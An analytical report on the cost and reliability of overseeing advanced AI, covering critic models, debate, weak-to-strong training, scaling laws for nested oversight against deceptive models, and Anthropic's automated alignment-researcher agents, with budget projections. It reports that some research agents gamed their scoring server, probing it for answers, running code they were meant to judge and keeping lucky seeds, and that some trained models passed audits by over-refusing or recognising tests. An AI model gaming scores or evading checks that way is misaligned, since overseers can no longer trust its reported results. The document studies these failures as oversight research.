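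To train a critic, a developer needs examples of work with known flaws. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that a model had written. On code with naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that weren't there, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

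The same method can apply to critiques. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging a critique of a critique is easier than judging the critique itself, and found some support for this in experiments with people and with models. Each level adds model output and, if the pattern holds, makes the person's judgment easier.

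The compute costs far less than the human time. Suppose a critic model reads a rollout of 500,000 tokens, at no more than $15 per million, and lists ten possible flaws that an expert can check in ten minutes each. The reading costs at most $7.50 and the expert's time costs $250, which together are about a quarter of the $1,000 for a full check. For 100,000 judgements, the total falls from $100 million to about $26 million. If half of the listed flaws are imaginary, half of the expert's time is wasted.

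A reviewer who checks only the critic's list saves effort but will miss whatever the critic missed. If the critic finds 80% of the serious flaws, one in five passes as correct. Critics should help most with errors that someone can point to, such as the misreadings and the unknown earlier work in the *TASTE* discussions. They can do little to settle a disagreement over how future systems will behave.

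### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks a winner. Exposing the other's mistakes helps each copy win. Proponents hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that honest arguments tend to win and training the debaters on the judge's verdicts makes them more honest.

Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with judges who held differing views on disputed factual claims, such as claims about COVID-19. Judges who read a debate between two AI advisers were about 10% more accurate overall than those who consulted a single adviser. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream views and about 5% for sceptics. These gains are useful, but the claims had known answers and were short enough for a person to follow, whereas a 27-hour software project may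 have thousands of details for debaters to dispute.

Length also helps a dishonest debater, which can split a false argument into so many steps that the honest debater knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step without an infeasible amount of computation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules in which one debater breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. It proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that small changes in those estimates don't substantially change the final answer. The paper doesn't show whether real work meets that condition, or whether human judges follow the rules well.

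Debate uses more compute than critiques but can use less human time. If each side makes three statements of 500 words, the judge reads 3,000 words, which takes 12 minutes. Allowing half an hour per decision, the judge's time costs $75. If the debaters reread the full 500,000-token rollout before each of the six statements, they process 3 million tokens, for at most $45. One judgement then costs about $120, and 100,000 cost about $12 million. Caching would cut the compute further. The comparison with a full check is fair only if the debate verdicts are as accurate as those from a full check. By the formula above, if guesses are left in the data, a judge who is right 60% of the time needs about six times as many debates as one who is right 75% of the time, which removes most of the saving.

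### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model trains on labels from a weaker supervisor, some of which will be wrong. The developer hopes that the stronger model will learn what the supervisor meant without copying its errors. This can work because the stronger model may already have learned the right concept in pretraining, so the labels only need to show which concept to use.

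Researchers usually let a small model play the part of the human. They measure how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels the method closes:

gap recovered = (result − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model with correct labels − weak supervisor)

If a supervisor scores 60% on a task, a model trained on its labels scores 84%, and the same model trained on correct labels would score 90%, then training on the supervisor's labels recovers 80% of the gap between 60% and 90%. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) recovered close to 80% on language tasks when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, after they changed the training to let GPT-4 disagree with its supervisor when it was confident. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about a tenth of the gap on predicting which chat responses people prefer, the task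 most similar to preference training.

Debate can also be combined with weak-to-strong training. In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025), the weak supervisor read a debate between copies of the strong model before labelling anything. This improved both the supervisor's labels and the strong model trained on them. Anthropic has since used AI agents to search for better weak-to-strong methods.

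This approach uses the least human time, because the price of a label doesn't depend on how hard the strong model's work is. At $10 each, 100,000 labels cost $1 million whether the model works for an hour or a month. It also needs only modest compute, since each experiment is a fine-tuning run, although researchers need another run with correct labels to measure how much of the gap they closed.

Testing a trained model on hard tasks still requires expensive expert judgements, because the developer needs trusted answers to compare with the model's. Getting answers to 400 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $400,000 and let the developer measure accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Those 400 judgements are 250 times fewer than the 100,000 in the earlier example, but the test is possible only if experts can judge the tasks. Where they can't, the developer has to assume that results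 from easier tasks carry over to hard ones.

The experiments are also a flawed model of the real problem, because human mistakes differ from a small model's. A small model's mistakes may look random to a large model, which can then ignore them. Human mistakes are systematic, and a strong model trained on billions of pages of human writing can predict them very well. It may learn to produce what a person would approve of, mistakes included, because that fits the labels better than the truth does.

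### How oversight fails as the gap widens

How well all these methods work depends on how far the system is ahead of whoever checks it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that dependence by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to deceive it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player 400 points behind can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

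A model's rating in a particular game can differ from its general ability. Engels and colleagues found that skill at a game stays flat until a model reaches some minimum general ability, then rises roughly in a straight line, then levels off. If skill at deceiving rises faster with general ability than skill at catching deception, the overseer falls further behind even when both models' general ability improves by the same amount.

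"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" uses curves fitted to four games to calculate how well nested oversight would work. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. For a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the calculated success rate of the best arrangement was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

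Adding steps doesn't always help, because every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a natural advantage worth 400 points in some game, perhaps because flaws are easy to demonstrate. A single step against a system 400 points stronger succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Three steps give 56% and four give 52%. Without the advantage, each step succeeds less than half the time, and extra steps only lower the total.

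More compute therefore brings a limited improvement at a given gap. Nested oversight uses very little human time, because the intermediate models cost little to run and people have to check only the weakest system in the chain. But a developer who relied on it for the backdoor task would miss about nine deceptions in ten, and would have no human labels on the hardest work to reveal the misses. The four games are simplified and the success rates are calculated from fitted curves, so the rates are poor forecasts for any real system. The difference between the games is better evidence. Oversight succeeded about five times as often in debate as in the backdoor task at the same gap, so a developer may gain more from changing the form of the check than from paying for a stronger checker.

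## Paying for the search for better alignment methods

Critiques, debate and model-written training data are all methods that somebody had to find, usually after many attempts that failed. Using a method can cost very little by comparison. With Anthropic's advice data, testing the candidate datasets would cost hundreds of times as much as writing the final one. An estimate should keep the two costs apart:

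cost of applying = data + final training run

cost of finding = building the tests + attempts × (researcher time + training + testing)

A developer pays to apply an alignment method to every model it trains, but it pays to search for a method only at the start and whenever the current one stops working on a newer model.

Researcher time tends to be the largest cost of the search. If one person takes two days to try a method, at $150 an hour, twenty attempts cost $48,000 in wages and take eight weeks. Two Anthropic studies in 2026 tested whether AI agents could make the attempts instead.

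### Nine agents and a single score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues chose weak-to-strong training for *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* because one number, the share of the performance gap recovered, measures progress on it. Their weak supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong model 4 billion, small enough for a training run to finish in under two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on chat preferences, and the best result recovered 0.23 of the gap.

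Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code. They chose their own ideas and experiments, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Within five days and 800 agent-hours, they recovered 0.97. Computing and model calls cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The researchers' attempt probably cost a similar amount. Two people working seven eight-hour days put in 112 hours, worth $16,800 at $150 an hour, before compute. So similar spending bought about seven times as many hours of agent work as human work. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a system that beats its baseline by spending far more hasn't necessarily found a better method. Spending doesn't explain the gap here, but the tasks differed because the people tuned existing methods, while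 the agents could invent new ones.

The 0.97 also partly reflects fit to one dataset, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and adjust to the score. On data they hadn't worked with, their best method recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human-tuned result was about half as high. Another of their methods recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

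Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports no statistically significant improvement in the trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Wen and colleagues put the gain at 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the full account identifies it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat data. Neither account describes a production test of the method that reached 0.97. The tested method relied on the untrained model's own judgment of which response was better, and on production data that signal was too weak to correct the labels. The team tried only one idea and one simple way of extracting the signal, so the trial provides little evidence about the agents' other methods.

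Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, ignoring the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also extracted answers from the scoring server by changing their prediction on a single question, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up.

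The researchers hadn't predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries, but the $18,000 doesn't include the staff time this took.

### Ten failures at about $1,100 each

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks. Each failure had its own target model of 2 to 7 billion parameters and its own team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents. The teams worked in parallel for up to 48 hours.

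In each round, an agent read the shared results and wrote a short paper describing a new method. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip to train the target model, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The program measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero.

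The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model calls, compared with the $150 an hour that the team paid human researchers. A full run cost

5 agents × 48 hours × $4 = $960

Each failure involved roughly 150 methods, and training took half an hour per method, which added 75 GPU-hours, or $150 at $2 per GPU-hour. The total was about $1,110, or $7.40 per method, excluding the chips that scored the models, the literature review and the monitoring.

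Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and automated audits found less of the targeted behaviour in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each method. At $150 an hour, a single method could cost $1,200, more than a complete agent run. The agents overtook the best human method after 6.4 hours on average, by which time five agents would have used about $130 of model calls.

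But the people submitted an idea without ever seeing a result, while the agents could learn from about 150, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. It shows that trying many ideas and scoring them beats submitting one untested proposal, but we don't know how the same researchers would have done with 48 hours and a GPU.

### How much of the gain is real

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top one would appear about 2.6 standard errors better than it was. The benchmarks had around 200 test examples each, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time. Luck could therefore add about nine points on one benchmark, or roughly half that after combining several. That is small compared with closing 96% of the gap, but it matters for a method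 that closes 26%. The audits are better evidence, because the team didn't use them to choose a winner.

Those audits suggest that part of the search was unnecessary. On a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The results were similar for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. Across all ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. A team that stopped there would spend less than $300 per failure.

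The methods also had side effects. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, and its paper describes the rest as "largely preserving" it. The web version by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The team's check would have caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be noise, but it is hard to explain all ten that way. A developer would have to accept the lower performance or pay for further work to restore it.

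The most important limit is the supply of tests. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, closed 2% on a second, and worsened results on a third. Repeating this with three different jailbreak benchmarks and eight agents each gave the same result, with almost none of the improvement carrying over to other benchmarks.

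A search therefore needs several benchmarks per failure, plus at least one that the agents never see. The team manually inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. If finding and checking a benchmark takes a researcher one day, five benchmarks cost $6,000 in researcher time, more than five times as much as the agent run that uses them. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, and writing a new one would take much longer.

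### Search costs on larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each search used 12 agents, each with its own eight H100 chips. The table compares the costs at $4 per agent-hour and $2 per GPU-hour.

| | One failure, small model | Ten failures, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 12 |
| Hours | 48 | 168 |
| Model calls | $960 | $8,100 |
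| GPU-hours | 75 | 16,100 |
| GPU cost | $150 | $32,300 |
| Total | $1,110 | $40,300 |

Running the agents was most of the cost on the small models, but on the larger ones the chips cost four times as much as the agents. Some of that cost was avoidable, because the search on the 72-billion-parameter model found its best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions didn't improve on it.

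Testing could cost even more. The team scored every trained model with 548 audit conversations, and the 32-billion-parameter search produced about 340 models. At 83 cents per conversation, the price of the cheapest basic audit in the tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, this would cost about $155,000. The actual cost was probably lower, since the team ran its scoring software on its own chips and may have used shorter conversations.

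Several of the highest-scoring models in these searches looked safer partly because they refused harmless requests, so the team rejected them. The best accepted 32-billion-parameter model scored 21.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of the ten failures, while the highest-scoring rejected one reached 48. Without a separate test for over-refusal, the search would have selected a less useful model.

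In the study's most realistic experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agents tried over 50 training sets in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

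That ratio compares the final training set with a full production process and leaves out the roughly 50 attempts it took to find the set. The agents also optimised for the same kind of audit used in the comparison, and only for ten failures, while production training has to cover many more. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through later reinforcement learning, which removed most of the benefit of alignment documents in OpenAI's experiment. The result is good evidence that a small dataset can fix failures someone can already measure, but weak evidence that it could replace production training.

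### Whether compute can replace researchers

Wen and colleagues argue that alignment research has more promising directions than people to pursue them, and that agents turn compute into progress. Anthropic's summary also suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. The August study provides some evidence for this, since 30 agent runs that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction.

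Ideas are also cheap outside Anthropic's experiments. *rTaste* (2026) tested agents that proposed small experiments and had other agents carry them out. A single researcher agent produced about 13 sound, valuable and new experiments per $100. But soundness depended on which model carried out the experiments. Auditors judged 18% unsound with Claude Opus 5.5 and 3% with GPT-6.1 Sol, so someone has to find the unsound ones before anyone relies on them.

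Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the hard part of alignment research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers have to decide what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one, and how to combine many such results into an estimate of whether the next system is safe. They can't check these answers by deploying a dangerous system to see what happens.

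They expect agents to make such errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so a hundred studies by the same model provide less evidence than a hundred by different people. Under the correction used earlier for correlated audits, 100 studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

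The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and they chose a problem with an objective score. Their results and the August ones support replacing researchers' labour with agents on such problems, but don't show that agents can judge work that has no objective score, which the models in *TASTE* did poorly.

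The work left to humans limits how much agents can speed up research. Suppose researchers spend 80% of their time proposing and running experiments and 20% building tests and judging results. If agents did the proposing and running instantly and for free, the same researchers could complete five times as many projects. If building tests and judging results took half their time instead, they could complete only twice as many.

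Supervising an automated search can cost more than the compute. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent ten weeks researching neural network designs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost $4,800 at $2 an hour. A person supervised it for one to two hours a day during active phases. Over 50 working days, that supervision would cost $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour.

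The main disagreement is over how much a large supply of measurable research could help with research that is harder to measure. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly optimistic. He divides research into work that improves a score, ordinary science with testable predictions, and conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking about it. He argues that agents could do huge amounts of ordinary science on how models generalise from tasks people can check to harder ones, and that the results would help people decide when to trust agents with conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues reply in effect that extending those results to tasks nobody can check is one of the judgements people get wrong. Current experiments can't settle this because they all use tasks that can be scored.

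### Carlsmith's practical worries

Carlsmith also lists ways that automation could fail for lack of resources, even if the agents are capable and don't deliberately sabotage the work.

Data for training and testing research agents may be scarce, because alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent research and few experts who can give feedback. Collecting more takes a lot of expert time, as the work on *TASTE* showed. Carlsmith thinks this shortage could prove more fundamental than the other barriers.

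Carlsmith says developers may not put in the tedious work, or "shlep", that automating a task requires, such as building the software around the model and working out the details of its training. In the April study, agents without distinct starting directions all settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, and prescribing a workflow also hurt results. In the August study, agents that couldn't see each other's findings closed 17% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23%, though each figure comes from one run. Both teams published their code, so others can avoid some of this work.

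Companies may invest too little compute, money, staff time or leadership attention in the search for better alignment methods. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-led research and development used about 12%.

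Even 6% is a large sum at Anthropic's scale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the 6% share applied to all of it, safety work would get about $14 million a week, enough for about 340 of the $40,300 searches. The 6% and the $5.9 billion may not cover the same compute, and safety work has many other uses for its share. Anthropic also says that customers want more compute than it can supply, so any chip used for a safety experiment could serve paying customers instead. Still, a company of this size can't blame the price of the search for leaving a measurable failure unfixed.

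Even good automated researchers may not have enough time if AI capabilities advance quickly. Carlsmith has no clever answer and argues that developers would still need to slow down. The agents in the August study worked quickly because the failures they studied appear in short tests. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only during work that lasts days. If testing each method took 24 hours instead of half an hour, testing 150 methods, five at a time, would take a month.

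## Projecting alignment costs to more capable models

Tests and checks take longer as models take on longer work, so a budget that covers alignment this year may not cover it in three years. One rule is enough for a rough projection:

next year's share of budget = this year's share × growth in the amount needed × change in price ÷ growth in budget

Each factor is a multiple, so 1 means no change. Suppose alignment takes 2% of a developer's budget. If the amount needed triples next year, the unit price halves, and the budget doubles, the new share is 2% × 3 × 0.5 ÷ 2 = 1.5%. If these growth rates hold, the same factors apply to each later year. The share rises only when the amount multiplied by the price grows faster than the budget.

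### Choosing the budget

Final training runs are a small part of what developers spend, though their cost is a popular yardstick because it is easy to estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The MiniMax figure drops to about 12% without one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

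A $50 million alignment bill would have been about 10% of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024 (about $500 million), but about 1% of what it spent on all research compute (about $5 billion).

The compute used in a single training run also doesn't grow steadily. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Pretraining at that scale would cost $160 million to $370 million by the earlier estimate, or 3 to 6% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in half a year. If a developer's runs stay the same size while its spending on labels doubles, that spending will double relative to the cost of each run, even if the company's total budget has quadrupled.

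Research compute is therefore the better denominator for training and testing costs, while the cost of serving customers is better for safeguards that run whenever people use the model. The two can grow at very different rates. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total compute bill rose 3.8-fold, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that the part for training, research and internal use rose about 4.9-fold, while the cost of serving customers rose 2.3-fold.

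### Budgets, chips and prices

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year.

The supply of chips grows more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The largest developers can increase their computing power faster than that for a while, because most AI computing power still goes to other users, by Epoch AI's estimate. Once these developers hold most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

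Until then, developers bid against each other for scarce chips. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* says that spot prices have risen more than 40% since February 2026, and cites a report that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips. That is about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot price. These chips are much faster than the ones priced at $2 per GPU-hour in the earlier estimates. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

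Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set, and another that found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

Answers can become cheaper even as chip-hours become more expensive, because newer models need far fewer chip-hours for the same answer. The right price to use in the rule depends on the job. If last year's model can still write the training data or judge the responses, the estimator can use the 13-fold fall. If the job always needs the newest model, the price falls much less. Anthropic's September 2026 updates cut the cost per task by about 40% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and the cost of typical workloads by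 about 25% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

### Three cases over three years

The table applies the rule to three kinds of alignment work. Each starts at 1% of a budget that grows fourfold a year.

| | Fixed amount of model-written data | Labels refreshed with every model | Expert checking that grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the amount needed | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Change in price | 1/13 | 1 | 1 |
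| Growth in budget | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Share after one year | 0.02% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Share after two years | 0.0004% | 0.06% | 6.3% |
| Share after three years | 0.000007% | 0.016% | 16% |

The common starting point makes the trends easy to compare, but the actual shares differ. As a share of $40 billion a year, testing twenty variants of a small model-written dataset (about $45,000) is roughly 0.0001%. The $7.1 million estimated for general preference labels is 0.02%. Expert checks on 100,000 pieces of work that each take 27 hours, at $1,000 per check, are 0.25%.

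The cost of model-written data falls so quickly in this case because of the generous assumptions that the same amount works for every new model and that a model of fixed ability can write it well enough. If the developer needed its newest model to write the data, and the price of using that model didn't fall, the share would still drop from 1% to 0.016% after three years. To hold the share at 1%, the amount of data would have to grow fourfold a year if the price stayed flat, or 52-fold a year if the price fell 13-fold a year.

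Growth like that is more plausible than it sounds. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a Jevons paradox, in which compute gets cheaper but people use so much more of it that total spending rises. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. If alignment researchers use agents in the same way, the data will stay cheap, but searching for it will take a growing share of the budget.

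The label case assumes that each wholly new model needs one new set of labels, and that the size of the set, the price per label and the number of new models the developer trains each year stay constant. Moving from $10 labels by general raters to $40 labels by experts would quadruple the bill once, and one year of budget growth would offset it. The share stays up only if labeling costs rise repeatedly. For example, it would stay at 1% if the number of new models and the price per label both doubled every year.

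Vendors' sales offer a rough check. If Mercor kept up its June pace for the rest of 2026, its revenue for the year would be at least 2.6 times that of 2025. If the cost of labels grew at that rate, their share of the budget would fall from 1% to about 0.3% in three years, more slowly than in the table. Mercor's growth probably overstates the growth in spending on alignment, because it may be taking business from rivals and much of what it sells is used to teach models skills.

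The share rises only for expert checking. The time horizons METR measures double about every 3.6 months, so they grow about tenfold a year (12 ÷ 3.6 = 3.3 doublings). If checking takes a fixed fraction of the time the work would take a person, the time per check also grows tenfold a year. The share then grows 2.5-fold each year (10 ÷ 4) and 15.6-fold over three years.

This projection becomes unrealistic when converted into hours of work. After three years, a model would be doing tasks that take a person 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years. Checking one task in a quarter of that time would take 6,750 hours and cost about $1 million. The 100,000 checks would cost $100 billion and occupy about 340,000 experts full-time for a year. That is only about 4% of the budget, which would be 64 times $40 billion, or $2.6 trillion. The developer would run out of experts long before it ran out of money,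 so this cost would fail the supply test before the share test.

The $2.6 trillion is no more believable, since Epoch AI puts the whole world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated value would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, less than three times its current rate of spending. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also estimates that raising the money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, but that estimate covers the next step in Anthropic's growth, not a 64-fold increase. If budgets grow more slowly, the share rises faster. The next table shows the share after three years, again starting from 1%.

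| Growth in budget per year | Checking time grows 2-fold a year | 4-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.13% | 1% | 16% |
| 3-fold | 0.3% | 2.4% | 37% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.5% | 4.1% | 64% |

The growth of checking time is just as uncertain. Naam argues that the length of research tasks agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far less between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If the budget grows fourfold a year, checking time must double every six months to keep its share of the budget constant, and its share falls if it grows more slowly.

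Other assumptions have a smaller effect or a one-time effect. If experts' wages rose 20% a year because of high demand, the 16% share would become 27%. If checking time grew with the square root of task length, because reviewers sampled parts of long work, it would grow 3.2-fold a year and the share would fall to about 0.5%. A critic model that cut checking time to a quarter would reduce the share from 16% to 4%, but at 2.5-fold growth a year the share would return to 16% in a year and a half.

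### Leike's argument about fixed costs

Leike claims in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT didn't depend on the model's size, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken similar effort. Such costs would shrink as a share of the budget, like the labels in the first table.

Part of the cost does behave this way. Labelling instructions, a constitution and 100,000 labels cost the same for a model of any size. Compute does not, because every token in a training run or an audit costs more on a larger model. If F is the fixed cost, B the budget and v the part that grows with the budget, then

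alignment's share = F ÷ B + v

Suppose fixed costs are 8% of today's budget and v is 2%. Alignment's share of the budget falls from 10% to 2.8% if the budget grows tenfold, and to 2.1% if it grows a hundredfold. Leike's argument therefore implies that the alignment tax shrinks toward v as budgets grow, so the size of v matters more and more.

The rise in Meta's post-training bill between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 is a partial test of Leike's view. The amount of preference data hardly changed, as he would expect, and the increase came from bigger models and a larger team. Leike had also anticipated the larger team, because he thought the higher cost of a large model justifies more effort on aligning it. Spending on the team is partly a choice, so it doesn't show that larger models need more alignment work.

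Some evidence suggests that more capable models need less compute and data for alignment. According to IT之家, Kaplan compared the scores of four recent Claude models in Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that more capable models are also better at recognising tests, which could lower their scores without improving their behaviour. Anthropic may also have spent more effort aligning the larger models.

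A bigger weakness is that size is no longer a good guide to ability. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A model of the same size can then take on work ten times longer. Even if Leike's claim is true of size, it doesn't help with the expert-checking case, where the cost depends on ability. Leike acknowledged this limit, since he expected existing techniques to stop working at some point on more capable models.

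### A 1,000% tax on 1% of the work

Leike also argued that a very high tax can be affordable when it applies to a small amount of work. Suppose AI systems do the alignment research for each new generation, and an unaligned system would need compute worth 1% of the new system's development cost to do it. If an aligned system needs 1,000% more compute, the research would cost 1% + 10% = 11% of the development cost.

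The arithmetic holds, but the 11% is a share of the original cost. Alignment work adds to that cost, so its share of the new total is 11 ÷ 110 = 10%.

Leike's example depends on the 1% figure. Anthropic spends 6% of its AI research compute on safety work, and a 1,000% tax would raise that to 66%, leaving about a third for everything else. The example therefore supports a heavy tax only on a narrow set of tasks, and much of what Anthropic counts as safety work may not need one.

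Leike added the condition that the tax must not be much higher for each new generation than for the last, because otherwise the taxes compound. Suppose the same alignment work needs 11 times as much compute in one generation, and this multiplier grows another 11-fold with each later generation, while the budget grows fourfold. Alignment's share of the budget rises from 11% to 30% and then 83%. If the multiplier stays at 11, the share falls from 11% to 2.8% and then 0.7%, because the work is fixed while the budget grows.

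He also considered a one-time search for a solution that works at any level of ability. In that case, the search's share of any one budget does not matter. Society only needs to raise more money than the search costs before time runs out, so a tenfold or even hundredfold tax may be acceptable unless the amount raised would be close to the cost.

### What competition allows

Companies that sell to the public can tolerate less of an alignment tax. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because API customers can easily switch suppliers. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more cautious safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, although the products also differed in other ways.

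Anthropic's accounts suggest that a 10% cost increase is easier to absorb now. In the first half of 2026, the company kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A 10% rise in serving costs would take about 1.5 cents more, which the company could pay without raising its prices. Alignment methods are more likely to drive customers away through effects they notice, such as refusals or slow answers.

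But Anthropic has more demand than its compute can serve, and it earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving compute in that half-year. The cost of a safeguard is therefore the lost sales, which can be several times the cost of the chips.

Compute spent on safety research also delays the developer's next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company giving up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, giving up 20% of it delays the company by ln(1.25) ÷ ln(4) = 0.16 years, or about two months, and giving up half delays it by six months. The delay stays the same as long as the share does. This calculation assumes that progress depends only on total compute; if AI systems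 speed up their own development, a small early delay could grow.

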